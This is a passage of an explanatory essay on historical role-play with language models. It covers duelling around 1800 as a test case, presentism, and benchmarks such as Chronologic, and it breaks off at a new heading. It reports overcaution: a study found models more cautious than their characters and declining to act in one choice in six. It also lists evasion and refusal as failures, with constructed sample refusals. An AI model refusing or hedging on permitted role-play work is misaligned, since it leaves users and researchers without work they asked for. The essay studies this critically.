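# Asking Language Models to Answer from the Morals of a Past Era

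## What it means to ask a model for the morals of another time

Historical role-play with language models means asking a chat program to answer as somebody from the past, such as a Victorian, a medieval judge, a Stoic or Lord Nelson. The program uses a large language model, a statistical system that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. Students try it to find out how people once thought, and some social scientists hope to use the answers as evidence in place of surveys that nobody took at the time. Both want more than old-fashioned wording. A Victorian's opinion of divorce, for example, should rest on Victorian morals, but a reader has no obvious way to tell whether it does.

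### Four different requests

People who ask for the morals of a past era may want any of four things, and an answer that serves one can be wrong for another.

The question "What did English people around 1800 think of duelling?" calls for a description, which the model gives from a present-day standpoint. It may report that opinion was divided, mention what happened later, and add that historians disagree. A good answer is roughly what a good historian would write.

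A model told to "answer as a British officer of 1800" has to speak as a typical person of the time. It usually has to take a side, and it has to leave out whatever the officer could not have known. The answer depends greatly on how specifically the request describes the speaker. In *Chronologic*, a set of test questions built on English-language texts from 1831 to 1930, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) warn that asking for a "Victorian" view produces stilted talk of propriety, although people in 1876 differed among themselves as much as people do in 2026. Their questions therefore name a narrower speaker, such as an American fashion writer in the 1870s.

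Asking a model to answer as Nelson himself is a different request. A named figure may have left letters and speeches to check the answers against, but his quirks reveal little about his contemporaries. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) separates the two kinds of speaker, using ten historical figures and five generic characters matched to their eras, so that one person's quirks are not mistaken for the outlook of an era.

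Last, someone may ask a model to reason as a Stoic. A doctrine has premises and a way of arguing from them, so a model can apply it to questions that no ancient Stoic faced, and the test is whether the conclusion follows from the premises. A doctrine isn't tied to a period, so a person today can reason as a Stoic while knowing about vaccines. Few people in any period lived by one doctrine alone, so a sound Stoic argument may be a poor guide to what a Roman senator would have said in conversation.

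### How a chat model comes to speak in a role

Developers build a chat model in two stages. In the first, a training program has the model predict the next word in a stretch of text (strictly a token, which may be part of a word), then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct word a little more probable. Many billions of repetitions produce a base model, which can continue a sermon or a message-board quarrel in the same style but does not reliably do what a user asks. In the second stage, called post-training, developers train the model further on sample answers and on judgements about which of two answers is better, until it follows instructions and keeps to the company's rules. The rules and most of the judgements come from people alive now, and this stage produces much of the caution and even-handedness that users see in chat assistants.

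A persona prompt tells a model to answer as a given person or type of person. It changes only the text that the model is continuing, not the model's internal numbers. A prompt to answer as "an officer of 1800" makes words such an officer might use more probable and words from a modern advice column less probable. The model can draw on everything about such officers in its training text, which presumably includes far more later novels, film scripts and textbooks than letters by officers.

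The prompt also does not undo post-training. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of characters in simulated story worlds, removed the persona at every decision point and compared what the character had done with what the model did alone. Across 40 stories and six models, the model was more cautious than the character wherever the two differed, and on one choice in six it stayed cautious where the character would have pressed on. That figure applies to story characters and does not carry over to a duellist of 1800, though the tendency toward caution may well. Researchers who want a deeper change have to fine-tune an existing model on a small set of period texts or train one from scratch on nothing written after a fixed date.

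### Five parts of a faithful answer

Fidelity to a past morality breaks down into five things that a researcher can check separately.

- **Knowledge.** The answer uses what the speaker could have known and nothing later.
- **Style.** The wording and form suit the date and the kind of speaker.
- **Stance.** The answer takes the side on the moral question that such a speaker would have taken.
- **Reasons.** It rests that side on grounds the speaker would have given.
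- **Spread.** Over many answers, opinion divides about as it divided among people of the time.

Spread can only be measured across a set of answers. If two thirds of officers held a view and a model states it every time, each answer takes a defensible stance, but the set overstates how common the view was. A model can just as easily get one of the other four right and another wrong. For example, it can write flawless prose in the style of 1800 while expressing the morals of 2026, so a high score for style is no evidence about stance.

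### "May a gentleman refuse a duel?"

Duelling around 1800 makes a good test because the record shows people of the same country and decade giving opposite answers. English law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, and the Articles of War, the army's disciplinary code, forbade duelling. Yet the prime minister, William Pitt, fought a political opponent with pistols in 1798. According to Regimental Rogue's *Duelling in the Army*, the bans did little because officers and magistrates came from the same class and felt bound by its code of honour. In UK Parliament's *supply duelling*, the record of an 1844 Commons debate, a member still calls the army's ban a dead letter.

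James Macnamara, a naval captain, stood trial in 1803 for killing a Colonel Montgomery after their dogs fought in Hyde Park. In his statement to the jury, given in the Newgate Calendar's *Captain Macnamara*, he argued that a man who must lead others into danger cannot let them think he kept himself safe by accepting what custom regards as disgrace. He granted that religion and reason put obedience to the law first. Nelson testified that Macnamara "would not take an affront from any man", and meant it as praise. Counsel had told the jurors that they must convict Macnamara of manslaughter if he fired the fatal shot, but they acquitted him after about twenty minutes.

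An officer could be punished for not seeking a duel, even though the army prohibited duels. Alpha History describes an officer named Beilby who answered a captain's taunts only with an angry letter. His fellow officers refused to dine with him, and a court martial found him guilty of having received such language "without taking proper notice of it".

Religious ministers taught the opposite. Isaac Watts wrote in the first half of the eighteenth century, and his works were still appearing in 1813. He called duellists criminals whose blood God would require of them, and feared that few repented even when they had the time. He imagined a gentleman asking whether a man must bear all affronts, and replied that the law already offers some remedy for injuries that do real damage.

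Two constructed answers follow. No model produced them and nobody in 1800 spoke them, but the grounds come largely from Macnamara and from Watts. First, the officer:

> He may, and the chaplain will commend him for it, but I should not care to serve beside him. Men go where an officer leads because they believe he would stand there himself, and one who pockets an insult has told the whole mess what he is. I do not dispute the law or Scripture. If he is offered an honest explanation, he should take it, but otherwise he must go out.

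And the clergyman:

> He may, and he must. Whoever kills his neighbour over a punctilio is a murderer before God, whatever a jury can be got to say, and he who falls goes to judgment in the act of his sin. If he is truly injured, the courts are open to him. He will lose some standing in company, but we were never promised that doing right would spare us that.

Neither man represents the views of everyone in 1800, or even of his whole profession. Millingen's *The History of Duelling* lists duels by the Rev. Mr Bate in 1777 and 1780 and by the Rev. Mr Allen in 1782. The question hardly arose for men below the rank of gentleman. Riley's *Matter of Honour* describes farmers and businessmen who never accepted the duelling code, including Sussex farmers whom officers tried to provoke into duels in 1810 over hunting and damage to farm property.

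Even one educated man might hold several moralities. William Paley's *Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785) became an integral part of the Cambridge curriculum, according to Le Mahieu's *Paley's Moral Philosophy* (2002). It lists three rules of life: the law of honour, the law of the land, and the Scriptures. On duelling, the law of honour demanded what the other two forbade. A later moralist, Dymond, found it remarkable that Paley included honour. In *Essays on the Principles of Morality*, he objected that the law of honour binds only those who have agreed to it, much as a reading-room's regulations bind its subscribers.

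### How answers go wrong

A model can fail to answer as someone of the period would in several ways. In reversion, it accepts the period role but states a present-day moral position. In caricature, it exaggerates the traits that distinguish the period from the present. *Chronologic*, by Underwood and colleagues, reports that caricature persists in recent frontier models, which give characters from nineteenth-century novels inappropriate thees and thous and make women exaggeratedly pious. In evasion, the model takes no side where the speaker would have taken one, and in refusal it declines the role or the question. In a role-breaking disclaimer, it speaks as a modern assistant, remarking on what the speaker cannot yet know. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) found such disclaimers in up to 20 per cent of generated passages, depending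 on the model. The models tested date from 2024, so the rate may be out of date.

These constructed answers show each failure for both speakers:

| Failure | Officer | Clergyman |
|---|---|---|
| Reversion | "Certainly. No insult is worth a life, and a man's worth does not depend on what others think of him." | "Yes. Violence never settles a conflict. The two of them should talk about why the remark hurt." |
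| Caricature | "Refuse? Zounds, sir! I have shot three men before breakfast for a crooked glance!" | "Nay, thou wretch! Hellfire awaits thee, and all who so much as look upon a pistol!" |
| Evasion or refusal | "There is much to say on either side, and each gentleman must consult his own feelings." | "I am not able to give advice about violent encounters." |
| Disclaimer | "As an officer in 1800, I would not yet know that duelling will die out in Britain, but I would say he must fight." | "Modern readers may see this differently, but from my perspective in 1800 it is a sin." |

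The reverted clergyman reaches the same verdict as the faithful one, so a test that records only whether the speaker permits refusal would pass him. Only his reasons show that he has reverted. The same test would catch the reverted officer, because the period's answer to his question differs from today's. It would also pass both caricatures. The choice of question therefore matters as much as the choice of measure, and a study that scores only stance will undercount reversion wherever past and present morals lead to the same conclusion.

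Evasion can also be hard to tell from real moral conflict. Macnamara acknowledged the claims of religion and law before the jury, but he had still fought, and he gave his reason. The evasive officer in the table has no reason to give. A single odd answer proves little, since some officer may have thought that no insult was worth a life, but a hundred simulated officers who all thought so would be stronger evidence of evasion.

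### Presentism

Historians call the mistake behind reversion "presentism", and have long argued over it. In a 2002 column for the American Historical Association, Lynn Hunt, then its president, used the word for both the habit of interpreting the past in present-day terms and the shift of historians' interest towards recent periods. Only the first sense bears on role-play. At its worst, Hunt wrote, this habit encourages "moral complacency and self-congratulation", because people in the past constantly fail to meet our standards. She did not conclude in favour of relativism, since she still considered David Hume's racism a relevant finding, and she asked historians to maintain a tension between present concerns and respect for the past.

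*All history is presentism* (John Q, 2022) defends presentism and quotes the Harvard historian David Armitage, for whom the word has been "a term of abuse". When James Sweet, a later president of the same association, attacked presentism in a 2022 column, the result was "an academic firestorm", according to History News Network's *Two Cheers for Presentism*. The defence seems strongest for requests to describe past morals. A reader in 2026 who asks what people thought of duelling has present-day reasons for asking, and a description may fairly address them. A model answering as an officer of 1800 is speaking for someone who would not have that reader in mind. A presentist historian judges the dead by today's standards, whereas a reverted answer attributes those standards to the dead.

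Hunt's remedy, curiosity about difference, can lead to caricature. She noted that remote periods are interesting partly because people then thought and acted in some ways as we do, and a caricature leaves out those similarities.

### Why checking is hard

A company can ask nurses whether its model speaks plausibly as a nurse, but nobody from 1800 is alive to judge a model that answers as someone of that time. Experts are an imperfect substitute. In the 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues asked three experts whether passages could have come from a writer in 1914, and the raters agreed 79.4 per cent of the time. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because "plausible" was twice as common a verdict as "not plausible". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.554. The raters had particular trouble judging attitudes, such as how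 ethnocentric a passage had to be to suit 1914.

*Time Machine Experiments (2026)* builds on the finding that people tend to see past societies as more moral than the present one. Survey data, so far as they can settle the matter, do not support this belief. The finding seems to conflict with Hunt's complaint that people feel morally superior to the past. Perhaps people think their great-grandparents were kinder to their neighbours but worse about slavery. Either bias makes a reader's sense that an answer "sounds right" a weak test of its accuracy.

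The texts come mostly from people who could write and get into print. Underwood and colleagues concede in *Chronologic* that a benchmark grounded in published writing rests disproportionately on elite experience, and that it would be very difficult to build one that represents a random sample of people from the streets of 1850. The people whose words survive also had purposes in writing or speaking. Macnamara was asking a jury to acquit him, and may have conceded more to religion than he would have among fellow officers. Watts was arguing against readers who evidently disagreed with him, so his pages are evidence of both his own view and the one he condemned.

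The spread of opinion is the hardest of the five parts to recover, because modern opinion polling began only in the 1930s. A researcher studying 1800 can quote officers who thought refusal a disgrace and clergymen who thought it a duty, but cannot say what share of either group shared that view.

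## Comparison with what people of the period wrote

The most direct check on a period role is to compare the model's prose with writing from the period. Ted Underwood of the University of Illinois and a changing group of colleagues have done this twice, in 2025 and in 2026. They are interested in research more than conversation. They find it plausible that the New Woman novel (fiction about women who wanted independence) changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, but nobody can rerun the period without those novels to find out. With a model that wrote as people did then, a researcher could fine-tune one copy with the novels and another without them, and see whether the two differ on marriage. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) makes convincing period prose a condition for such experiments, because a model that cannot write it will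 carry that fault into every comparison based on it.

### Three ways of writing like 1914

In their 2025 study, Underwood and colleagues started with the cheapest method, a prompt. They gave GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, passages from books first published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue in the same style. Some prompts contained one passage and others twenty. They gave the same passages to GPT-1914, a model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. GPT-1914 has 774 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is tiny by current standards. Training it took 90 hours on eight graphics processors and cost $1,440 by the team's estimate.

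One passage, from 1913, ended by introducing the use of cold light in photography. GPT-4o continued with the drawbacks of flash in "wildlife and candid human photography". GPT-1914 wrote about collodion and gelatine plates, though it advised that the exposure "must not exceed one second at least".

To score the continuations in bulk, the team trained another model on American texts from 1810 to 2009 to predict a passage's year of publication from its wording. They compared the predicted dates for each model's continuations with those for real period passages, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. GPT-1914 scored 0.006. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one period passage in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so the extra examples did not help, and the predicted dates for its prose peaked in the twenty-first century.

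Fine-tuning did far better on the same measure. After training on about two thousand pairs of passages and continuations, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper relative of GPT-4o, scored 0.002. The team gave this result little weight because a judge that only estimates dates can probably rely on coarse features of style and miss a modern idea expressed in old-fashioned language.

So they turned to human readers and chose 250 harder passages, on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany. Another explained beri-beri, which doctors of the time often blamed on a fungus and now attribute to poor diet. Some passages differed from modern views more in attitude than in fact, such as descriptions of non-European places that included racial generalisations. The team wrote a short question that each passage might answer, then fine-tuned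 GPT-4o-mini on most of the questions and answers and tested it on the rest.

The expert raters, whose trouble in agreeing with one another came up earlier, accepted 48 per cent of the answers from plain GPT-4o-mini as plausible for 1914, 64 per cent of GPT-4o's and 80 per cent of the fine-tuned model's. Nobody had asked them to rate genuine passages in the same way, so there was no telling how good 80 per cent was. A second test fixed that. New readers saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three from models and one from a period book, and had to pick the real one:

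| Source of the passage | Times readers picked it as genuine | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 45 | 30% |
| Book of 1905–1914 | 83 | 56% |

The readers found the genuine passage more than half the time, compared with a quarter by guessing. They took the fine-tuned model's passage for the genuine one in three cases out of ten. The side-by-side layout seems to matter a good deal. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) showed Victorian excerpts to two humanities scholars, and both took about 40 per cent of the genuine ones for machine output.

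The researchers ended up doubtful about prompting. Raters accepted fewer than two thirds of the prompted answers, and even that share was probably too high, since they did not mark answers down for disclaimers that broke role. Fine-tuning on roughly 200 passages cost $29.50 and worked better, but readers could still tell the results from real period writing. The researchers tentatively conclude that a reliable simulation may require a model trained on period prose from the start, though they note that they tried only a few simple prompts and that prompting might yet prove adequate. Their result describes the models on sale in early 2025, and its findings about style no longer hold up well.

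### Naming the speaker and the date

*Chronologic*, which the enlarged team published in September 2026, is a much bigger test. Underwood and colleagues wrote 866 questions from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930, including diaries, letters, textbooks, trial records, novels and newspapers. They drew books at random from a large digitised collection and excluded well-known authors, whose work commercial models might have memorised. To include perspectives that a random draw would miss, they added books by women, the autobiography of a formerly enslaved man, and English-language books printed in Bombay, Madras, Peking and Tokyo. To check for memorisation, they blanked out 60 names in passages from 16 of the books and asked four models to restore them. The models got none right in 240 attempts.

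Most of the questions have little to do with morals. The model supplies a missing phrase, clause or opening sentence in 359 of them. Another 234 test facts and inference, and for 62 of those the right reply is "insufficient information", because nobody could have known the answer at the time. One of these asks a radio hobbyist of 1924 about an aerial that did not exist until the 1940s. The remaining 273 ask the model to write a short passage or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. They come closest to what a student wants when asking a chatbot to be a Victorian, and *Chronologic* reports them under "generation".

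Every question comes with a "metadata frame", a sentence or two specifying whose answer the model should give. For a factual question, the frame may name only a country and a date. For a generation question, it usually gives the kind of book, the author's background and the year.

A question about Thomas Babington Macaulay shows why the frame of a past era's morals is needed. According to the headnote to his *On Empire and Education*, Macaulay was in Calcutta from 1834 to 1838 on the British "Supreme Council for India", where he wrote a Minute on education. History in the Margins' *Macaulay's Education Minute* recounts that he admitted reading neither Sanskrit nor Arabic, then claimed that no orientalist he knew would deny that "a single shelf of a good European library" outweighed the native literature. Asking how central he was to Western education in India therefore partly means asking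 who deserves credit and whether India needed rescuing.

The frame for this question names a 1922 history by Baman Das Basu, an Indian physician and nationalist. The authentic answer, from Basu's book, credits Indians themselves with introducing Western education and points out that the Hindu College opened long before Macaulay wrote his Minute. One of the wrong answers (the team calls them distractors) is equally authentic. It comes from an 1882 report by the British government of India, which says that Macaulay's advocacy was decisive, and it could have been the right answer under a different frame. The two sources contradict each other, as the officer and the clergyman do about duelling. A model that gave the 1882 view when asked for Basu's would be wrong but not anachronistic.

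### Scoring by likelihood

*Chronologic* offers two ways of marking. The first compares the probabilities a model assigns to a set of possible answers, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If the model's developers have released its internals, a researcher can feed in the question followed by each possible answer and read off the probability of every word. The answer with the highest probability counts as the model's choice.

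The overall measure on this route is a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a model assigns to each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and confidence improves a model's score only when its answer is right. On a question with one right answer and four wrong ones, a model that gave every option a probability of 0.2 would score 0.16. The seven models in the published results scored between 0.1574 and 0.1628, which suggests that none had much well-placed confidence.

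The best of them was talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). It picked the authentic answer on 24.9 per cent of the generation questions scored this way. A modern counterpart of the same size, trained on web text, did so on 13.6 per cent, and Qwen 2.5 7B, a small modern model, on 9.5 per cent.

Models trained on recent text can do worse than chance here. The right answer is a sentence or more of old prose, while some of the distractors are modern, and a modern model may assign modern phrasing a higher probability whatever its content. Underwood and colleagues give a small example of how the phrasing differs. A medical textbook of 1888 states that "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke". A present-day model, asked what makes blood flow, writes that the "primary driver" is the heart's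 contraction and relaxation. Every word of the modern sentence existed in 1888, but "primary driver" was rare before 1960 and, unlike "the real cause", it allows for other causes. The wording reflects a change in how people thought about causes that a reader would easily miss.

### Scoring what a model writes

The second route is to grade the model's free answers, since most people use a model by asking it questions and reading its replies. For 520 of the simpler questions, another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the answer with an authentic answer from the period without being told which is which. The model's answer passes if the judge rates it as good or better. When the team tested the judge on pairs for which they already knew the right verdict, both kinds of error stayed below 5 per cent.

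A single pass or fail was too crude for the other 346 questions, which include all the generation ones. Could a Quaker periodical in the United States really have said this about the treatment of Indians in the 1860s? An answer can be nearly right. For these questions the team built a scale out of head-to-head comparisons, using a method called the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each competitor a strength, written π, such that

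P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

If one answer has three times the strength of another, it should win three comparisons in four. With θ for the logarithm of π, the same rule reads

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ))

so only the difference between two strengths matters. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo's work on chess in 1928, and the Elo ratings of chess players are a close relative.

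For each question, a second judge, Claude Sonnet 5, first compares all the reference answers with one another, including both authentic passages and distractors. It uses a list of reasons for rejecting an answer that human editors drew up. These comparisons determine each reference's strength. The judge then compares the new answer with every reference twice, once in each order, to find where it ranks among them.

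Hamilton and colleagues explain that strengths stay finite only if the competitors cannot be split into two groups, one of which never loses to the other. With five to eight answers to a question, the authentic passages often beat every distractor. When they do, the data alone would push the two groups infinitely far apart. Underwood and colleagues add a mild prior assumption to keep the strengths finite, and they acknowledge that the size of the gap then depends more on this assumption than on the evidence. The order of the answers is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them.

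One question worked through in the appendix is about coastal guns. It is framed as a discussion by a United States Army engineer in 1861, and the model has to say whether rifled guns will replace the new large smooth-bores. Two authentic passages have strengths of 4.33 and 1.40, and a passage by Claude Opus 5 has a strength of 1.34. By the formula, the weaker authentic passage would beat Claude's about 51 times in 100, and the stronger one about 95 times. GPT-4o wrote that the two kinds of gun would coexist "until rifled technology matures further". Its answer beat two distractors, lost to two others and received a strength of −1.65. The judge does not record its reasons, but the team suspects that the closing phrase lowered the answer's strength, because a man of 1861 could not be sure that rifled guns would win out.

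The last step converts the distance between an answer's strength and the average strength of the authentic passages into a score between 0 and 1, using an S-shaped (logistic) curve. GPT-4o's answer was about 4.5 below the authentic average and scored 0.159. To learn how far apart two acceptable answers can be, the team took questions with several authentic answers, held one out and scored it as though a model had written it. They then set the curve so that held-out authentic passages average 0.90. A curve based only on the data would have given them an average between 0.33 and 0.65. This choice makes generation scores easier to compare with the rest of the test, but it means that a score of 70 out of 100 can be interpreted only relative to the 90 set for authentic passages.

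Six human readers chose between pairs of model answers to 90 questions, and their choices give the scale some support. They agreed with one another 66.7 per cent of the time and with the automatic ranking 68.9 per cent of the time, on pairs that the team had deliberately made difficult. For every ten points between two models' generation scores, the chance that a reader prefers the higher scorer's answer to a random question rises about five percentage points above 50 per cent. Gaps under about eleven points may be noise.

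Two further judges, both small models, assess only style. One estimates when a passage was written. It was trained on passages from 1700 to 2020 so that it could detect prose that sounds too old as well as too modern. The other classifies passages as genuine period writing or machine imitation, and was right on 88 per cent of test passages. The team turns each judge's output into a score by ranking each answer among real passages of similar length and date. A language model whose answers were indistinguishable from the real passages would score about 100. The two scores are called "date fidelity" and "human authenticity".

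### From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra

| Model | Generation | Date fidelity | Human authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 19.6 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 65.8 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period prose | 53.8 | 98.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.0 | 94.2 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong frames | 54.3 | 91.0 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 92.3 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 99.3 | 23.7 |
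| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 94.8 | 24.0 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.9 | 76.7 | 27.4 |
| talkie, conversational version | 32.9 | 87.7 | 32.1 |

GPT-4o did badly, as it had in 2025. The style judge dated its answers 79 years too late on average, and GPT-6 Astra's four years too late. The 2026 results suggest that a prompt is enough to get a leading model to write in the manner of a given decade, whereas the 2025 study had found that it was not. *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery* (Humphries, 2026) describes a later OpenAI model that does not appear in these results.

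Generation scores also improved, by 18 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 and by almost 28 more to GPT-5.6. Astra and GPT-5.6 differ by only 0.3 points, far below the eleven-point threshold for a meaningful difference. Both score well below the average of 90 for genuine passages, although both scored above 90 on the factual questions. Part of the gap between their factual and generation scores comes from the marking, since a factual question can earn full marks and a generation question in practice tops out near 90, but most of it reflects weaker performance on generation.

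Astra scored 99.3 for date fidelity but only 23.7 for human authenticity because the two judges measure different things. Its answers have the vocabulary and syntax of the right decade but still share habits with other machine prose. Underwood and colleagues advise against giving the authenticity score much weight, because fine-tuning raises it so easily. Their fine-tuned GPT-4.1 reached 88.4 for authenticity and wrote better period passages than the untuned version, but its score for filling in missing words fell from 65.6 to 38.9.

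Talkie led on likelihood but trailed badly on free answers, where its conversational version scored 32.9 and the base model 12.6. Training only on old text does not teach a model to follow complicated instructions or to tell 1840 from 1920. Talkie's free answers came out about 13 years too late, perhaps because more of its training text dates from the end of the period.

To test whether the frames affect the answers, the team shuffled them, giving GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong speakers and dates. Its generation score dropped from 68.0 to 54.3, so it was evidently using the frames. But it still scored ten points higher than GPT-4.1 did with the correct ones. A good part of a high score must therefore come from something other than fit with the named speaker, such as general skill with period prose or clues in the question. A score of 71.7 does not mean that a model's answers are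 72 per cent faithful to the speaker.

The team took answers that had scored below 0.5, paired each with the authentic passage, and asked the model that had written the answer which of the two better fitted the context. The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, picked the authentic passage between 71 and 84 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. A multiple-choice test would therefore greatly overstate how well a model can write in a historical voice, because models can often recognise the authentic passage even when they have failed to write a good answer themselves.

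The team also suggests that a model might improve by criticising its drafts, and that the first plausible historical chatbot may come from more self-conscious reflection rather than from keeping a model ignorant of the present. This nearly reverses what the 2025 paper tentatively proposed. Neither study had a model revise its answers and scored the result, so the suggestion is still a guess.

### Thees, thous and pious women

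Underwood and colleagues read the answers and found that recent frontier models "overplay and caricature" the features of historical prose that depart from present-day norms. Their examples include the misplaced thees and thous and the exaggerated piety mentioned earlier. They call the mock-archaic dialogue "Wardour Street", an old name for sham-antique English that comes from a London street once known for its dealers in imitation antiques.

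This is the best available evidence of caricature in current models, but it is weaker than the scores reported alongside it. It comes from scholars reading answers, with no count of how often the fault occurs or in which models it is worst. The automatic dating does not detect it either. A model that overdid its archaisms badly enough should be dated too early, but Astra's answers tend to be dated slightly late. Piety and formality are signs of the period, so a judge that looks for such signs has no basis for penalizing a few too many.

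*DRESSing Up LLM* (2025) contains an extreme version of the fault. It pushed a model towards an older English by altering the model's internal activity, without relying on a prompt. Asked to book a meeting with the user's boss, the altered model offered to "ordain a meeting with thy eminence". Another editing method produced "I doth recall", which is wrong in Elizabethan English because *doth* goes with *he* or *she*. These sample outputs don't measure how common the fault is, but they show that a model can use a period's words without following the rules that governed them.

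Machine pastiche can also be too vague. In an informal trial, the *Chronologic* team gave Claude Opus 5 four sentences about sleeves and asked which came from an American ladies' magazine of the 1870s. One of the others, written by a model, described a sleeve widening towards the elbow and ending in lace, "which gives a light and graceful effect". Claude identified it by its lack of detail. A real fashion column names the fabric and the cut because the reader has to know what to ask for in a shop, and a genuine sentence in the set lists piqué, nainsook and Valenciennes lace without judging any of them. A model may well be vague about morals in a similar way, writing a Victorian lady who is devout in general, whereas a real one would have belonged to a particular church and had a view on whether trains should run on Sundays.

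### Questions with a moral in them

The team keeps most of the questions offline so that future models cannot train on them, but the published sample includes several about belief or conduct.

One question is what anyone can affirm about the fate of the soul after death, to be answered in the manner of *The Theosophical Forum*, a New York religious periodical, in 1903. The authentic answer is that the personality retreats at death into the germ from which the body grew, and that another body will grow from it unless the person's deeds have destroyed its vitality. The wrong options include a claim that a man's character at the moment of death decides his immortal destiny and an argument for bodily resurrection. Some of these become correct when the same question appears with a different frame.

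The last distractor states the doctrine correctly but fails because it describes the creed from outside, when the task was to speak from within it. It begins "According to Theosophical doctrine" and summarises what theosophists believe. No theosophist writing for other theosophists would have put it that way. A model that learned a doctrine mainly from reference books can easily make this mistake.

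The answer to one question is a line spoken by Yealh-neddy, an arrogant man in *Kin-da-shon's Wife*, an 1892 Alaskan novel by the American writer Carrie Willard. He has cut the thongs from a girl named Sha-hehe and wants her healed. In the book he tells an old woman to cover and heal the girl "against the time I come again. I shall want her then." Two of the distractors follow the scene closely. One has him demand healing "lest the sea claim her", and the other opens with "Ho!" and calls for her to be "made whole". Both sound older and grander than the original, but they leave out what makes him frightening, his assumption that the girl is his to come back for. A faithful answer reproduces Willard's idea of a wicked Alaskan man, which is evidence about American novelists in 1892 but provides very little evidence about Alaskans.

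Writing on other subjects can also reveal moral attitudes. A 1910 book on Argentina remarks that French trade will flourish "wherever there are women and luxury". In the test question, this clause is missing and the model must choose it from a set of options. One wrong option reverses the remark, saying that French trade withers wherever there are "scarcity and simplicity".

Reversals of this kind expose a weakness in the benchmark as a test of moral stance. In Underwood and colleagues' analysis of errors on the 346 partial-credit questions, distractors that negate the authentic answer beat the models' free answers 44 per cent of the time on questions that had one. Real period passages from the wrong source did so only 20 per cent of the time. So the judge often rated a passage that contradicts the source, presumably in much the same words, as a better fit than a model's answer. The models'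 answers may have had worse faults, or the judge may have given period wording more credit than it deserved. The published figures don't separate the two, because *Chronologic* gives one mark for fit with a context and no separate mark for the side an answer takes. On the Macaulay question, a model could lose the same points for siding with the British government as for sounding like a textbook.

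Claude models judge all the content, so no Claude model is among the candidates. The team would want a different judge, separately checked, before scoring Anthropic's products. About two thirds of the questions fall between 1881 and 1930, so the early Victorians get less attention than the period's name might suggest. The search for neglected voices did not remove the bias towards the elite noted earlier. The psychologist Michael Varnum and his co-authors, who hope to use models of old text to study the minds of past societies, concede that surviving texts in general have the same bias, according to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*.

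The likelihood scores, the neglected half of *Chronologic*, may matter more than the headline scores to anyone interested in how opinion was divided. A free answer shows that a model can produce one acceptable reply, but not how common that view was. Likelihoods could in principle show more. Underwood and colleagues sketch an experiment that would take a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book, change the date, country or genre in the frame, and measure how the probability of the advice changes. This might show that novels already treated some conduct as normal while advice books still condemned it. However, Underwood and colleagues judge that no model they tested scores well enough on likelihood to support the experiment.

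## Comparison with recorded public opinion

Opinion polls show what share of people took each side, which period prose cannot. In 1936 Gallup's interviewers asked Americans whether they approved of a married woman earning money "if she has a husband capable of supporting her". A researcher who knows the wording, date and result of a poll can ask a model the same question and compare its stance with the poll result. Asking many times also lets the researcher compare the spread of answers.

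Polls record which of several fixed answers people chose, but rarely why. They also start late, with Gallup's archive beginning in 1935, the General Social Survey (GSS) of Americans in 1972, and the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, in 1981. Studies that rely on polls therefore test models on the fairly recent past, and their findings apply to 1800 only by analogy.

### Filling in the missing years

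Even long-running surveys have gaps, because each round can include only a limited number of questions and new ones tend to be added after an issue has attracted attention. For example, the GSS did not ask about same-sex marriage in the early 1970s. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) tried to estimate how Americans would have answered a question in years when the GSS left it out, a task they call retrodiction.

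Kim and Lee's system represents each question, respondent and survey year as a list of numbers. Alpaca-7B, a small language model of the time, produces the list for a question from its wording. Training produces the lists for respondents and years from survey answers given between 1972 and 2021. A small network then uses the three lists to estimate the probability that a particular person would have agreed with a particular question in a particular year, and survey weights convert these individual predictions into a national percentage. Kim and Lee call this fine-tuning in a broad sense, although the training does not change the language model.

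To test the system, they had it predict GSS answers that they had hidden from it. They also compared its estimates with other pollsters' results for years when the GSS had not asked the question. They describe its performance as strong on both tests but modest on questions the GSS had never asked. They also use the system to date the rise in support for same-sex marriage.

The system's information about each period comes from the survey. It can estimate an opinion for 1974 because people answered other questions that year, and the language model contributes only the meaning of the words. The method therefore cannot estimate opinion from before the first survey, and it does not ask the model to play a role. Kim and Lee had doubts about prompting a model directly, partly because training text leans towards recent years and might make predictions of past opinion less accurate. Two studies from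 the autumn of 2026 support this concern.

### Naming a year in the prompt

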